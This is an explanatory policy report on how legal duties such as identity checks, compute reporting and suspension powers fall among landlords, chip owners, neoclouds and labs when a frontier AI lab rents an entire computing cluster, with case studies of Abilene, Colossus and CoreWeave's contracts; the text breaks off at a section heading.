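# Who the law should bind when an AI lab rents a whole computing cluster: the chip owner, the operator or the lab

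## How does one lab come to use a cluster that others own and run?

An AI computing cluster is a large group of specialized chips connected by a fast network so they can all work on a single job. Frontier labs such as OpenAI and Anthropic, which develop the most capable AI models, need tens or hundreds of thousands of these chips to train a model and then run it for customers. Most of these labs do not own the chips they use, according to Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI hardware. A lab often rents an entire cluster for several years, while one company owns the building, another owns the chips and a third keeps the machines running. Governments have begun to attach duties to such clusters, including export licenses for the chips, identity checks on customers, reports on electricity use and safety rules for the models. The law has to specify which company must comply with each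 duty, and when a cluster is rented, it could be any of several.

The chips are mostly GPUs (graphics processing units), and most of those come from Nvidia. Google designs a competing chip, the TPU, and Amazon designs another, Trainium. Five American companies, known as "hyperscalers", own far more of this hardware than anyone else: Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Oracle. All but Meta rent part of it out. A neocloud is a younger, smaller cloud company that specializes in renting out GPUs. CoreWeave is the largest, and others include Nebius, Nscale and Lambda.

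Rental contracts differ in what they provide. In colocation, the customer rents space, power and cooling, and brings its own equipment. With bare metal, it rents whole physical servers and installs and controls the software itself. Infrastructure as a service (IaaS) is the broader term for renting basic computing resources on which customers run software of their choice, though statutory definitions vary. A neocloud is often both a customer and a supplier. It rents space and power from a landlord, much as a colocation customer does, and rents out servers to a lab. The industry calls capacity "dedicated" when the contract reserves particular hardware for one customer.

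Labs rent largely because they cannot borrow enough to buy. *Financing the AI Buildout* (Van Nieuwerburgh, 2026) prices a 200-megawatt campus for AI training at roughly $8.2 billion: $2.2 billion for the building, $0.4 billion for power infrastructure and $5.6 billion for computing equipment. OpenAI and Anthropic have no public credit rating and could not support financing on that scale alone. So they sign with hyperscalers, "effectively renting their balance sheet strength and creditworthiness", as Van Nieuwerburgh writes. Hyperscalers also increasingly prefer not to own everything, which adds more companies to the chain between the lab and the owners of the cluster.

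### The layers of a rented cluster

The facility owner, or landlord, owns the building and usually its connection to the electricity grid. The connection can matter more to a tenant than the building itself, because grid capacity, transmission access and permits can take several years to secure. Former bitcoin miners became landlords to the AI industry because they already had land with power and substations, according to *Neoclouds*, a survey of six such companies by the newsletter Measured AI. The facility operator, which may be the landlord or the tenant, runs the building's power, cooling and physical security.

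The chip owner holds legal title to the chips. It may be a little-known special-purpose company, which investors often set up to hold particular assets and the debt raised against them. Lenders rely on those assets for repayment. The cluster operator runs the servers, the network and the management software. In a neocloud's cluster, the operator is normally the neocloud.

An intermediary can sit between the cluster operator and the final user. For example, Microsoft gets computing power from neoclouds and rents it to its own customers, according to Epoch AI. A lab that rents through an intermediary may have no contract with the company that runs and repairs the servers it uses.

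Many companies can have a financial stake in one site, as in Ward County, Texas. Ionic Digital, which came out of the bankruptcy of the crypto firm Celsius, owns the site and mined bitcoin there until late 2025. In October 2025 it signed a lease of ten and a half years with a subsidiary of Nscale, under which the tenant pays for taxes, insurance, maintenance and construction. Nscale plans to install about 104,000 Nvidia GPUs and sell the service to Microsoft. Nvidia has guaranteed the first five years of Nscale's rent, up to $860.3 million, and Microsoft may take over the lease if Nscale becomes insolvent. Measured AI explains that the guarantee was needed because no lender would finance a single-purpose building on the unsecured promise of a company only a few years old. A chain of leases and service contracts like this one, from the facility owner to the final user, is a layered lease.

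A regulator can learn little from a company's trade name about which of these layers it occupies. Nscale is a tenant in Ward County and owns an entire campus in West Virginia, and both sites are meant to serve Microsoft. Fluidstack, another neocloud, operates five American sites and owns none of the buildings, while Crusoe builds power plants.

### How far ownership and use have come apart

Epoch AI measures computing power in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would reach the same peak speed. At the end of 2025, OpenAI used about 1.74 million H100-equivalents (90% interval 1.25 to 2.19 million) and Anthropic about 1.19 million (0.84 to 1.72 million), according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). Together they used a little under a fifth of the roughly 16 million running worldwide in the main scenario of Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most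 AI compute (yet)* (2026). The two labs' cloud partners own "virtually all" of the capacity the labs use, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026).

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* estimates that the five hyperscalers own over 70% of the world's AI computing power. Another Epoch AI summary puts their share nearer two-thirds, up from about 60% at the start of 2024. The two labs that rent most heavily are not among these owners. xAI was the only large independent lab that owned most of its hardware, and SpaceX absorbed it in February 2026.

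These are good estimates of who has the hardware, but a lawyer could not use them to establish title. Epoch AI assigns ownership "informally without strict legal/financial criteria". It credits rented chips to the cloud company that supplies them, and it may credit a technology company with chips that a joint venture or special-purpose company partly owns. Its working definition of an AI data center, a group of nearby buildings with "a shared hardware owner or facility operator", is similarly loose. The distinction between owner and operator hardly affects a count of megawatts, but it is very important in deciding whom to fine.

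Renting a whole site is common at the top of the market. The largest AI data center by power in Epoch AI's current data is a 1,037-megawatt site in New Carlisle, Indiana. Amazon owns it, and Anthropic is presumably the sole or main user. The third largest, in Abilene, Texas, draws 824 megawatts. Oracle owns it, and OpenAI uses it.

CoreWeave, in turn, rents the buildings that house its chips. Measured AI found that in early 2026 it sold its services from 49 data centers and leased essentially all of them, with its first self-built site due later that year. Its power supply has grown since, and *Record Second Quarter Revenue and Revenue Backlog Highlight Unprecedented Demand* (2026) gives 1.5 gigawatts in active use and about 3.7 gigawatts under contract. One landlord, Core Scientific, leases it about 590 megawatts across five sites. CoreWeave tried to buy Core Scientific in 2025 for $9 billion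 in shares, but the landlord's shareholders voted the deal down. Afterwards CoreWeave (2025) told investors that no single data center provider accounted for more than about 20% of its contracted power. A rule that binds the cluster operator would therefore reach all of CoreWeave's clusters through one company, while one that binds facility owners would have to go through many landlords.

CoreWeave, the biggest neocloud, has a much more concentrated customer base. Microsoft alone accounted for about 67% of its revenue in 2025. Because Microsoft is itself a cloud company, it may rent some of that capacity to another company that trains models on it.

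### Stargate Abilene: a separate company for almost every layer

Stargate is OpenAI and its partners' program of giant data centers, and its campus at Abilene was the first to open. Kirkland & Ellis' *Kirkland Advises Blue Owl Funds on JV and Financing* (2025), a law firm's press release, describes a $3.4 billion joint venture between Crusoe and funds of the investment manager Blue Owl to develop the campus's first 206 megawatts. JPMorgan arranged a $2.3 billion construction loan. In May, Crusoe (2025) announced the next phase, which brought the venture to $15 billion and the planned site to 1.2 gigawatts, with the investment platform Primary Digital Infrastructure as a further partner.

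Crusoe, the company most people associate with the campus, built it but owns little of it. In October 2024, Crusoe sold 92.3% of the joint venture to Blue Owl's real-estate arm and kept 7.7%, along with a $13 million development fee, according to Measured AI. The Decoder reported that Crusoe would also operate the facility.

Oracle, next in the chain, took a 15-year lease and supplies and installs the chips. In 2025 it was in talks to spend as much as $40 billion on 400,000 of Nvidia's GB200 GPUs for the site, according to a Financial Times report relayed by BeBeez. Oracle then rents the use of them to OpenAI, according to a commentary on the financing by Siegler, a technology writer. The campus has run on Oracle's cloud platform since September 2025. Its eight buildings can each hold up to 50,000 GPUs and now appear to be nearly full. Epoch AI puts the site at 1.02 million H100-equivalents,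 or about 403,000 GB200s at 2.53 H100-equivalents each.

An outsider can therefore identify who fills nearly every role, but only by relying partly on inference and press reports. The tenant is especially hard to identify from the primary documents. Kirkland & Ellis mention only "a Fortune 100 hyperscale tenant" on a long-term lease, and reporters identified it as Oracle. Oracle and OpenAI have not published their contract, so it is unclear whether Oracle owns every chip or leases some from a financier, and how much control OpenAI's engineers have over the machines. Both facts could determine who counts as "owner" or "operator" under a given law.

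If a statute bound "the owner of the data center", at Abilene it would bind a real-estate venture that has leased out its building until about 2040. An investment manager owns more than nine-tenths of the venture. The venture could report the building's metered electricity use, but it is hard to see what it could report about a training run.

### Anthropic at Colossus: the landlord is a competitor

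SpaceX makes the Grok models through its AI business, the former xAI, and has two very large clusters in Memphis, Colossus and Colossus II. In May 2026 it agreed to rent much of this hardware to Anthropic, a competitor. Because SpaceX was about to sell shares, it summarized the agreements publicly in its *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). Anthropic gets about 325,000 Nvidia GPUs, with the accompanying processors, storage and network, and pays $1.25 billion a month through May 2029. After the first three months, either side can end the deal on 90 days' notice. Anthropic keeps ownership of its models and data.

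Epoch AI reports that Anthropic has all of the first site and part of the other. SpaceX was training its own next model, Grok-5, at Colossus II when it filed the prospectus. It told investors that the structure lets it take capacity back for its own projects if it needs to. SpaceX is the landlord, the facility operator, the cluster operator and a rival developer.

SpaceX says it "own[s] and operate[s]" both clusters, which would seem to simplify regulation, since duties on the owner and on the operator would fall on the same company. But leases complicate the question of ownership. SpaceX's subsidiaries have more than $20 billion of lease obligations for AI equipment to Valor Equity Partners, an investment firm whose founder, Antonio Gracias, sits on SpaceX's board. Fortune (2026) examined these GPU leases as a possible conflict of interest. SpaceX accounted for some of them as failed sale-leasebacks,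 according to World Auto Forum's *SpaceX reveals Musk company links, from Cybertrucks and jets to stock investments*. In a failed sale-leaseback, a company sells equipment and rents it back, but accounting rules treat the money as a loan because the buyer never gained control of the equipment. One company may then hold title to equipment that stays on another's books. It is unclear whether these leases cover any of the chips that Anthropic uses.

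SpaceX's summary of the agreements gives the total number of GPUs but not the number at each of the two sites. It also does not specify who administers the servers or whether Anthropic receives them as bare metal. SpaceX named Anthropic in the prospectus, but its first quarterly accounts attribute 19.5% of revenue to a "Customer B", which The Next Web's *Elon Musk said SpaceX will hit $1trn in revenue by 2030* takes to be Anthropic. SpaceX would probably have published none of this if it had stayed private, so regulators cannot rely on stock-market listings to find out who uses which cluster.

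The contract figures also suggest that such a rental can be provisional. At full term the contract would bring SpaceX nearly $45 billion, according to The Deep Dive's *SpaceX S-1 Reveals Anthropic Is Paying $1.25 Billion a Month*. Yet all the cloud agreements that SpaceX signed that quarter total only $14.1 billion in contracted sales (SiliconANGLE, 2026). The 90-day exit probably explains most of the gap. Oracle's lease at Abilene, by contrast, runs for 15 years. Some parties in these chains can therefore leave much sooner than others, and a duty placed on the lab may no longer cover the cluster once the lab leaves.

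### The example cluster

Real arrangements differ in too many ways at once to test one law against another, so it helps to fix a single invented case. The example cluster has 50,000 current-generation GPUs at a 100-megawatt site. Four companies share it:

- A landlord owns the building and the grid connection, and its staff run the power, cooling and physical security.
- A special-purpose company owns the chips and leases them to the neocloud. It also carries the loans that paid for them.
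- A neocloud leases the hall from the landlord and runs the servers, the network and the management software.
- A frontier lab has exclusive use of the cluster for five years, and brings its own models, data and training code.

A 100-megawatt cluster of 50,000 GB200s is an ordinary size for the industry. It uses about as much power as one building at Abilene, where eight buildings total 824 megawatts, or 103 megawatts each. CoreWeave's site at Denton, Texas, had more than 50,000 GPUs of the same generation on roughly 130 megawatts in March 2026. The power figure is also consistent with the number of chips. Epoch AI allows about 2.09 kilowatts for each GB200, including servers and other computing equipment, so 50,000 of them need about 104 megawatts. Cooling requires additional power, so the 100 megawatts is a round number for the computing equipment alone. The cluster has the computing power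 of about 126,000 H100s, or roughly a fourteenth of what OpenAI used at the end of 2025.

A five-year term also has precedent. In September 2025 Nebius signed a five-year, $17.4 billion deal to supply Microsoft with computing capacity in a New Jersey building that the developer DataOne owns.

Van Nieuwerburgh's benchmarks put the building and its power infrastructure at about $1.3 billion and the computing equipment at $4 billion, if GPUs take up the full 100 megawatts. The price Oracle was reportedly discussing for Abilene would put the chips nearer $5 billion. On either figure, the chips are the most valuable thing on the site, and they belong to the special-purpose company, which may have no employees.

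| Role | Stargate Abilene | Colossus (first site) | Example cluster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facility owner | Joint venture of Blue Owl, Crusoe and Primary Digital | SpaceX | Landlord |
| Facility operator | Crusoe | SpaceX | Landlord |
| Chip owner | Oracle, as far as is known | SpaceX, possibly with some chips on lease from Valor | Special-purpose company |
| Cluster operator | Oracle | SpaceX | Neocloud |
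| Lab | OpenAI | Anthropic | One lab, exclusive use for five years |

The example leaves out the intermediary. If a hyperscaler rents capacity from the neocloud and supplies it to the lab, as Microsoft may do with some of CoreWeave's capacity, the hyperscaler could also plausibly be the "provider".

Legislators can impose a duty on an owner, an operator, a provider, a developer or a user. The choice of word makes little difference at a company that builds its own data center, buys its own chips and trains its own models. In the example cluster, the words refer to different companies, and some could refer to more than one. "Owner" could mean the landlord or the special-purpose company. "Operator" fits both the landlord, which runs the cooling, and the neocloud, which runs the servers. "Provider" most obviously means the neocloud, which provides computing power, but the lab also provides AI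 services to the public. The lab and its customers are both "users". Only "developer" clearly means the lab, and a developer's duties need not cover the building or the chips.

The four companies also differ in what they know and can do. The landlord sees how much electricity the hall draws. The special-purpose company can prove who bought the chips, but perhaps nothing else. The neocloud knows who its customer is and has access to the machines, while the lab knows what it is training. A law that picks the wrong company may bind one that cannot comply and place no duty on the one that could.

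## Who controls such a cluster in practice?

Control over a rented cluster includes legal title to the chips and control of the building's entrances, its electricity, the servers' management hardware, the network and the software. In the example cluster, no company has all of these. The neocloud can shut everything down within minutes but normally cannot tell what the lab is computing. The lab knows what it is computing and can stop one job without stopping the others, but it depends on machines that it neither owns nor houses. How the two companies divide the remaining powers depends on the type of service and on what the neocloud has promised not to do.

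### The chip owner has title but no password

The special-purpose company can sell the chips, pledge them to a lender and take them back if the neocloud stops paying. Owning the chips does not give it an account on the servers. It usually has no engineers, so it relies on the neocloud for almost any information about the chips beyond their serial numbers.

In CoreWeave's *Third Amendment to Credit Agreement* (2026), the borrower is a company named CoreWeave Compute Acquisition Co. IV. U.S. Bank and its trust company act as the lenders' agent, hold the collateral and keep the deposit accounts. Under another loan, CoreWeave assigned to a co-borrower the part of its March 2025 contract with OpenAI that covered one order, Phoenix 1. OpenAI's contractual supplier for that order may therefore be a financing vehicle, while CoreWeave's engineers do the work. A statute that bound whoever had contracted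 to supply the computing power could bind a company with no staff.

If the borrower defaults, the lenders can enforce their claim on the chips. This is a slow way to stop a cluster, and lenders would rather find another operator than remove the chips, because a running cluster with a paying lab is worth far more. Much of their influence comes earlier, when they decide what to finance. Credit-rating agencies assess a data center's manager and operator independently, according to the law firm Clifford Chance (2026), and a weak manager can hold down the rating however good the lease is.

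Lenders may also learn who the tenant is before any regulator does. CoreWeave's *Master Services Agreement* with OpenAI, signed in May 2025, allows CoreWeave to disclose OpenAI's identity to institutional lenders that need to know it and agree to keep it confidential.

### The landlord can stop everything or nothing

The landlord's staff know who enters the building, how much electricity the hall draws and how much heat it gives off. They can stop every job in the hall by opening a breaker or turning off the cooling, but they cannot stop one job without stopping the others.

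Electricity use gives some information about the work. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) notes that a server draws considerably more power when it is working than when it is idle, although power does not rise in step with performance. It also cites studies in which software recognized types of computation from power draw alone. But those studies covered various high-performance computing jobs, not frontier training, and a landlord's meter combines the power use of 50,000 chips into one number. The landlord could probably tell a busy hall from an idle one, and might be able to tell a long, steady run from demand that rises and falls with users' waking hours, but could not tell which model was running.

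A lease can move even these powers to the tenant. Under two leases of August 2025, a subsidiary of the former bitcoin miner TeraWulf let property in upstate New York to Fluidstack, "including all structures, equipment, facilities and fixtures", as TeraWulf (2025) told investors. Such a lease may put the tenant in charge of the transformers and chillers. The landlord may also not own the property. In TeraWulf's *Form of Recognition Agreement* (2025), which concerns a site in Hale County, Texas, Fluidstack's landlord is FS AB LLC, but the property belongs to another company, Aligned, and there is an underlying ground lease.

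### The neocloud holds the hardware controls

The neocloud's technicians can replace parts and pull any cable, but they rarely need to touch a machine to control it. A data center server normally contains a baseboard management controller, a small separate computer with its own network connection that keeps running when the main processor is off. With the controller's password, an administrator can restart the server or cut its power, install firmware, start it from a different disk, and read its temperature and power use. Cloud companies usually keep this password even when they rent out bare metal, because a customer who could rewrite the firmware might leave malicious code on the server for the next customer. This is less of a concern when one lab rents the machines for five years, so a lab with enough bargaining power could ask for access to the controllers as well.

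The network allows more selective control. The GPUs exchange data over a dedicated fast network, and a second network connects them to storage and the internet. Whoever administers the switches can measure how much data each server sends, when and to where, and can split the cluster into isolated groups. If the example cluster's chips came in racks of 72, as GB200s often do, shutting down the fast network would leave about 700 separate racks. Each rack could still run a finished model to answer users' questions, but the racks could no longer train a large model together.

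The neocloud's control starts to weaken at job scheduling. A scheduler is a program, such as Slurm or Kubernetes, that assigns jobs to machines. The neocloud runs the scheduler in a managed service, but the lab usually runs its own on bare metal. The scheduler's log lists each job with the account that started it, the servers it used and how long it ran, so it is probably the best single record of what happened on a cluster.

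### What bare metal and encryption hide

When a cloud company rents out virtual machines, it runs software called a hypervisor beneath the customer's operating system and can use it to observe much of what the server does. With bare metal, the cloud company runs no hypervisor. The lab installs the operating system and holds administrator rights in it, so it can read every file, decide which programs run and delete any monitoring software the neocloud has installed. The neocloud then needs the lab's cooperation to measure how busy each GPU is from inside the server, but it can still measure power and network traffic from outside.

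Encryption removes most of the operator's remaining access to the lab's data. If the lab holds the keys, a technician who removes a disk or copies data from a switch can't read the lab's stored files or network traffic. Data in memory used to be exposed while the chips worked on it, but many recent processors and GPUs, including Nvidia's H100, have a "trusted execution environment" that keeps code and data private even from the company running the machine. Cloud companies sell this as confidential computing. The operator can still see how many machines are in use, how much electricity they draw and how much traffic passes between them.

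The lab therefore has powers that nobody else in the chain has. It knows which model is running, what data went into it and who is using it. It can change or delete a model, or stop one while leaving the others running. It can also copy a model to another company's servers, so shutting down the cluster does not necessarily end the use of a model trained there. But the lab cannot prevent the neocloud from cutting the power, and it needs the neocloud for repairs.

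### What a provider could verify

Heim and colleagues considered which of these powers a government could use. The providers they had in mind own and operate their data centers, so in the example cluster three companies might have to pool their records to match those of one such provider.

They judged that verifying identity is likely to be feasible if a provider concentrates on the few customers who want very large clusters. Customers can fake much of what they enter in a sign-up form. The suggested remedy is "enhanced due diligence" from banking, which for a risky customer can include commissioning an intelligence report and tracing the company's ultimate owners.

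Compute accounting means estimating how many calculations a customer has used. The simplest method needs only billing records. It multiplies the number of chips by their peak speed, the time the customer had them and an assumed rate of use. The example cluster is equivalent to about 126,000 H100s, each with a peak speed of roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second. At 34% of peak, a rate Heim and colleagues use in one of their estimates, it would perform about 4.3 × 10¹⁹ operations a second and reach 10²⁶ operations in about 27 days. A 2023 American executive order, since revoked, required developers to report training runs above that total. Billing records cannot show whether the lab used the operations on one model or twenty, so the result is only an upper limit for any single run. A provider can refine the estimate using counters inside the chips or measurements of data flow to and from their memory,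 traffic between servers, or power use.

Workload classification, which means working out what kind of job a customer is running, is harder. It chiefly involves telling whether the customer is training a new model or using a finished one. A frontier training run keeps tens of thousands of chips steadily busy, produces regular traffic patterns among them and exchanges little data with the internet. Heim and colleagues interviewed six cloud companies and learned that providers often already collect such data to improve their services. They also cite classifiers that distinguished AI jobs across ten model designs with 95% accuracy, using an MIT dataset of more than 3,000 jobs.

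They were careful not to rely on that figure. The researchers in such studies had mostly run the jobs themselves, on a few hardware setups, and even a 5% error rate may be too high when a mistake means reporting an innocent customer to a regulator. The patterns also change as training methods improve, and a customer can alter them to disguise a run, though this would probably slow it down.

A provider could not find out which data trained a model, or whether the lab ran a particular safety test, without reading the lab's code and data. For the same reason, it can cut off the lab's account but cannot stop one dangerous model on its own. Confidential computing might eventually let a lab prove selected facts about a job without revealing anything else. In 2024, nobody had fully validated the technique for this purpose in commercial use.

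Verifying the customer's identity is almost trivial when the neocloud has only one, because it has negotiated a contract worth billions with the lab and knows who the lab is. The remaining work is to watch for changes in the lab's ownership and for anyone to whom the lab passes on capacity. Accounting is easier too, because every operation on the cluster belongs to the same customer. But the neocloud's total covers only this cluster. A lab could do part of a training run here and part on another company's machines, and only the lab, or a regulator with figures from every provider, could add up the parts.

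Classifying workloads is no easier when a lab rents the whole cluster. In an ordinary cloud, the size of a rental picks out the few customers worth examining. Here it identifies the lab on the first day but doesn't show what the lab is doing from hour to hour. The lab may be training one model, testing several others and serving a chatbot to the public, all at once, and the details of each job are as hard to read as they are in an ordinary cloud.

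Cutting off a cluster's only customer is technically simple because there are no other tenants to harm, but the neocloud would lose all of the cluster's income. Heim and colleagues warn that providers and developers with close ties, as in Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI, have unusually strong incentives to collude on false reports. A neocloud that earns most of its revenue from one lab seems to have much the same incentives.

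### What CoreWeave promised OpenAI and Meta

A contract can forbid much of what the hardware allows. Under its agreement with OpenAI, CoreWeave may collect statistics only about its own performance, such as uptime, error rates and capacity utilization, and only in a form that does not let anyone discover OpenAI's confidential information. Software that detected when OpenAI had begun training a new model would probably breach the agreement. The workload classification that looked feasible in 2024 would then need either OpenAI's consent or a legal requirement.

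CoreWeave's *Master Services Agreement* with Meta is more permissive on most points, which suggests that these limits are negotiable and not set by the technology alone.

| Subject | CoreWeave and OpenAI | CoreWeave and Meta |
|---|---|---|
| Service | Bare metal | Infrastructure, platform and container services |
| When CoreWeave may suspend service | A court or law enforcement order; a binding demand from a regulator with authority over CoreWeave; agreed maintenance; events beyond its control; unpaid bills; OpenAI's own request | At its sole discretion for emergency maintenance, network security or a government demand; also for unpaid bills |
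| Monitoring | Statistics on CoreWeave's own performance only | Meta's use of the service, but not the content of its data |
| Access to the customer's data | Only where the law or a binding demand requires it, after written notice | As needed to provide the service, or where the law requires it |
| Unlawful use by the customer | CoreWeave may claim an indemnity but may not terminate | A breach, for which CoreWeave may terminate if it is material and Meta does not cure it |
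| Passing on capacity | No resale or rental unless both agree, though OpenAI may serve its own customers | No rental or lease without CoreWeave's written approval |

If CoreWeave's engineers suspected that OpenAI was using a cluster illegally, they could not check, because CoreWeave has "no obligation (or right)" to search OpenAI's data for material that falls under a legal requirement. CoreWeave could not suspend the service on its own judgment or terminate the contract. It also does not appear free to volunteer its suspicions to a regulator, since the confidentiality clause allows disclosure to a government only when an order or the law requires it. Its only remedy would be the indemnity, under which OpenAI compensates it if someone else brings a claim.

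OpenAI, for its part, promises to obey all applicable laws and CoreWeave's acceptable use policy. CoreWeave has very little power to enforce this promise. If Meta broke the equivalent clause in its contract, CoreWeave could give notice, terminate after the deadline, charge Meta for the rest of the term and sell the servers or configure them for someone else.

The customer holds most of the inspection rights. OpenAI may test CoreWeave's systems for security weaknesses if it gives CoreWeave the results, and may ask for information about the security standards CoreWeave follows. Meta may cut off CoreWeave's access to Meta's information if it reasonably decides that CoreWeave has violated the agreement. The published text of the OpenAI contract gives CoreWeave no matching right to audit what OpenAI runs.

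CoreWeave has blacked out the liability caps and many of the deadlines in both contracts. It also removed the list of claims for which OpenAI must indemnify it. Two of these indemnities are still visible in the clause on liability caps, which exempts them from the cap. One covers infringement by OpenAI, and the other covers unlawful use of the service or violation of the acceptable use policy. The filing lists that policy as an exhibit but does not reproduce it.

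Other neoclouds have published less. In its notice of the Microsoft deal, Nebius describes the remaining terms as "customary", including service commitments, damages for late delivery and indemnities. Its obligations begin only once it confirms to Microsoft that it has the extra financing it needs. Either side may terminate if the other fails to correct a serious breach within 60 days, according to the technology site Red Hot Cyber, and Microsoft may also terminate if Nebius misses certain delivery dates.

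IREN, another former bitcoin miner, announced a five-year contract in November 2025 to supply Microsoft with GPUs for about $9.7 billion. It will house them in its own data centers in Childress, Texas, and receive 20% of the price in advance (IREN, 2025). It is also guaranteeing a subsidiary's $5.8 billion purchase of the equipment from Dell, according to a company filing reported by TechInformed (2025). One corporate group therefore owns the site, buys the chips and operates the cluster, but even here the legal owner of the chips may be a subsidiary.

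### Who can take over the lease

Guarantors, the larger companies that promise to cover a neocloud's rent, have control that matters only when something goes wrong. Google guaranteed $3.2 billion of Fluidstack's lease obligations to TeraWulf, according to Cooley's *Fluidstack Announces Three Data Center Lease Agreements* (2025). In return for such a guarantee, a guarantor may want the right to step in and take over the lease if the tenant fails.

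Cipher's *Recognition Agreement* (2025) sets out Google's rights at a site in Colorado City, Texas. A subsidiary of Cipher, a former bitcoin miner, owns the property and leases it to Fluidstack, and both are parties to the agreement with Google. The landlord must notify Google before it terminates the lease for a default, and Google may pay the overdue rent or remedy the default in another way.

If Fluidstack becomes insolvent or still does not pay, Google and the landlord have 90 days to agree on a new tenant. If they cannot agree, Google gets another 30 days to check the facts and choose between taking over the lease and paying a fee to have the landlord terminate it. In exchange for the fee, Google receives an ownership stake in the landlord equal to the fee divided by the total cost of acquiring and developing the site. Google can choose termination only after the first six years of the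 lease, or if the equipment in the hall can use less than half of a specified amount of power, which Cipher has redacted. Otherwise Google must take over the lease.

Google could become the tenant without signing anything further, because the agreement treats the transfer as executed if the three companies do not execute it within 15 days of Google's notice. Google must then offer certain Fluidstack customers with equipment in the hall up to 12 months to use the space and move out. A regulator that had registered Fluidstack as the operator would have to deal with Google instead, and some of the machines might belong to neither company.

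The arrangement in Ward County, Texas, splits these functions between two companies. Nscale leases the site's full 234 megawatts from Ionic Digital, according to The Energy Mag's *Nscale Wins $14B Microsoft AI Deal* (2025), and Nscale (2025) describes what it supplies to Microsoft as "infrastructure services". Nvidia guarantees the early years of rent, and Microsoft may take over the lease if Nscale becomes insolvent. Nothing reported about Nvidia's guarantee gives it a say in how Nscale runs the servers. Taking over the lease could give Microsoft possession of the building but not necessarily the chips, since a building lease does not transfer equipment that belongs to someone else or that a lender has a claim on.

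Microsoft's deal at Nscale's West Virginia campus combines several years of computing services with "a long-term data centre lease structure", according to the news agency AAP. If Microsoft is the tenant under that lease, it will both buy computing services and occupy the building.

Tenants also have power before a site opens, because lenders and guarantors will not commit without them. *Huang told Nscale to 'try less sleep'* (Dina, 2026) reports that in October 2026 Nvidia was in talks to guarantee billions of dollars of debt for a data center that Nscale is building for Anthropic. Anthropic can withdraw if the funding misses a deadline. Earlier that month, *Microsoft reportedly quits Nscale's UK data centre before IPO* (Dina, 2026) relayed a Telegraph report that Microsoft had pulled out as the main tenant of Nscale's planned site in Essex, which faced delays in getting a grid connection.

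Landlords and their lenders try to control who replaces a tenant. Clifford Chance advises that a tenant should need the landlord's consent to transfer a lease outside its own corporate group, and that consent should depend on the new tenant's credit rating or net worth. It also advises that the original guarantor should stay liable unless the new tenant passes that test. A company could show that it can pay the rent without knowing how to keep records of a training run.

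### Why a contract does not release the company that a statute names

These agreements bind only the companies that signed them, not a regulator. If a statute requires the cluster operator, here the neocloud, to file a report, the neocloud can pay the lab to prepare it and can claim compensation if the lab gets it wrong. But if no report arrives, the neocloud has still broken the law. Only the statute can change that, for example by letting the operator appoint someone else to take over the duty.

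CoreWeave's contract with OpenAI reflects this division. It counts fines owed to a state or federal agency as "direct damages", the kind of loss that one party can ordinarily recover from the other after a breach. The agency would still collect from whichever company the law had bound, and the two companies would then settle between themselves who bears the loss. But an indemnity is worth little if the company that gave it is insolvent, and courts in many countries will not enforce one that covers a deliberate offense. A contract also cannot shift the loss of a license from one company to the other.

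A legislature might require chip owners to record who uses their chips. In the example cluster, the owner is the special-purpose company, which would hire the neocloud to keep the records because it has no staff and the neocloud already has the information. If the neocloud went bankrupt and the records stopped, the special-purpose company would be liable. A regulator might then struggle to collect a fine from it, since its main asset is the chips and its lenders have first claim on those.

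Which company the law binds also affects when the neocloud can suspend a lab's service without breaking its contract. CoreWeave may suspend OpenAI's service on a regulator's binding demand only if that regulator has authority over CoreWeave or its affiliates. If a law binds the lab alone, the lab's regulator may not qualify, and would then have to get a court order or rely on OpenAI to switch off its own jobs. If the law also binds the neocloud, the regulator's demand is enough.

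The contract provides less clearly for a general duty that applies without any order, such as a ban on serving unlicensed labs. CoreWeave has promised OpenAI that it will comply with all laws that apply to its services, and the clause on events beyond its control mentions "government actions or restrictions". A court is also unlikely to enforce a promise to break the law. But CoreWeave would be cutting off one of its largest customers based on its own reading of a statute, which would be much riskier than acting on an order.

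## Would American rules for compute providers reach a cluster with one customer?

Three American texts have tried to put duties on the companies behind large computing clusters, using different verbs to define who is covered. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed identity checks by any American company that "offers" cloud infrastructure. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI required a report from those who "acquire, develop, or possess" a large cluster, and in September 2024 Commerce proposed a rule to carry that out. SB 1047, a California bill on AI safety, addressed anyone who "operates" one. None of the three is in force today, because Commerce never finalized either proposal, President Trump revoked the executive order in January 2025, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill. They are still worth testing on the example cluster because anyone drafting a new American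 rule could copy their wording, along with its ambiguities.

### "Offers": identity checks on foreign customers

The IaaS proposal began as a measure against foreign hackers, who rent American servers, attack from them and move to new ones before investigators catch up. In January 2021, Trump ordered Commerce to propose rules that would make cloud companies verify their foreign customers' identities. Biden's order added the concern that foreigners could train AI models that could automate such attacks. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of Commerce that also runs export controls, addressed both concerns in *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024).

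Its definition of an IaaS product covers anything that provides "processing, storage, networks, or other fundamental computing resources" on which customers can run software they choose, including operating systems. It expressly includes "dedicated" products, where "the total computing resources of a physical machine are provided to a single person", and gives bare-metal servers as the example. The test applies to each machine, so the provider's number of customers doesn't matter. CoreWeave's contract with OpenAI is for bare metal and would fit the definition almost exactly.

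The landlord in the example supplies floor space, electricity and cooling, none of which is a computing resource. It would probably become a provider only if it also rented out servers or ran the network. A looser reading by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2024) could seem to include a landlord that hosts the neocloud's machines. The firm took "dedicated" to mean the offerings of managed data centers, "where the provider hosts computers dedicated to serving a single client", which is broader than the proposal's own wording.

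A "U.S. IaaS provider" is any United States person that offers such a product. United States persons include companies organized under American law, so the American subsidiary of a foreign neocloud would count, but the foreign subsidiary of an American one would not. American resellers also count. The Bureau estimated that there were about 25 direct providers, and up to 1,837 providers if every firm that could resell cloud services did so.

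In the example cluster, the neocloud is the company that "offers" the service. The special-purpose company only leases chips to the neocloud, whose engineers manage the hardware themselves. An IaaS customer typically doesn't manage most of the hardware. The answer might change if the special-purpose company were the lab's contractual supplier. A company with no staff would then have to run an identity-checking program.

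### What a provider would have had to do, and for whom

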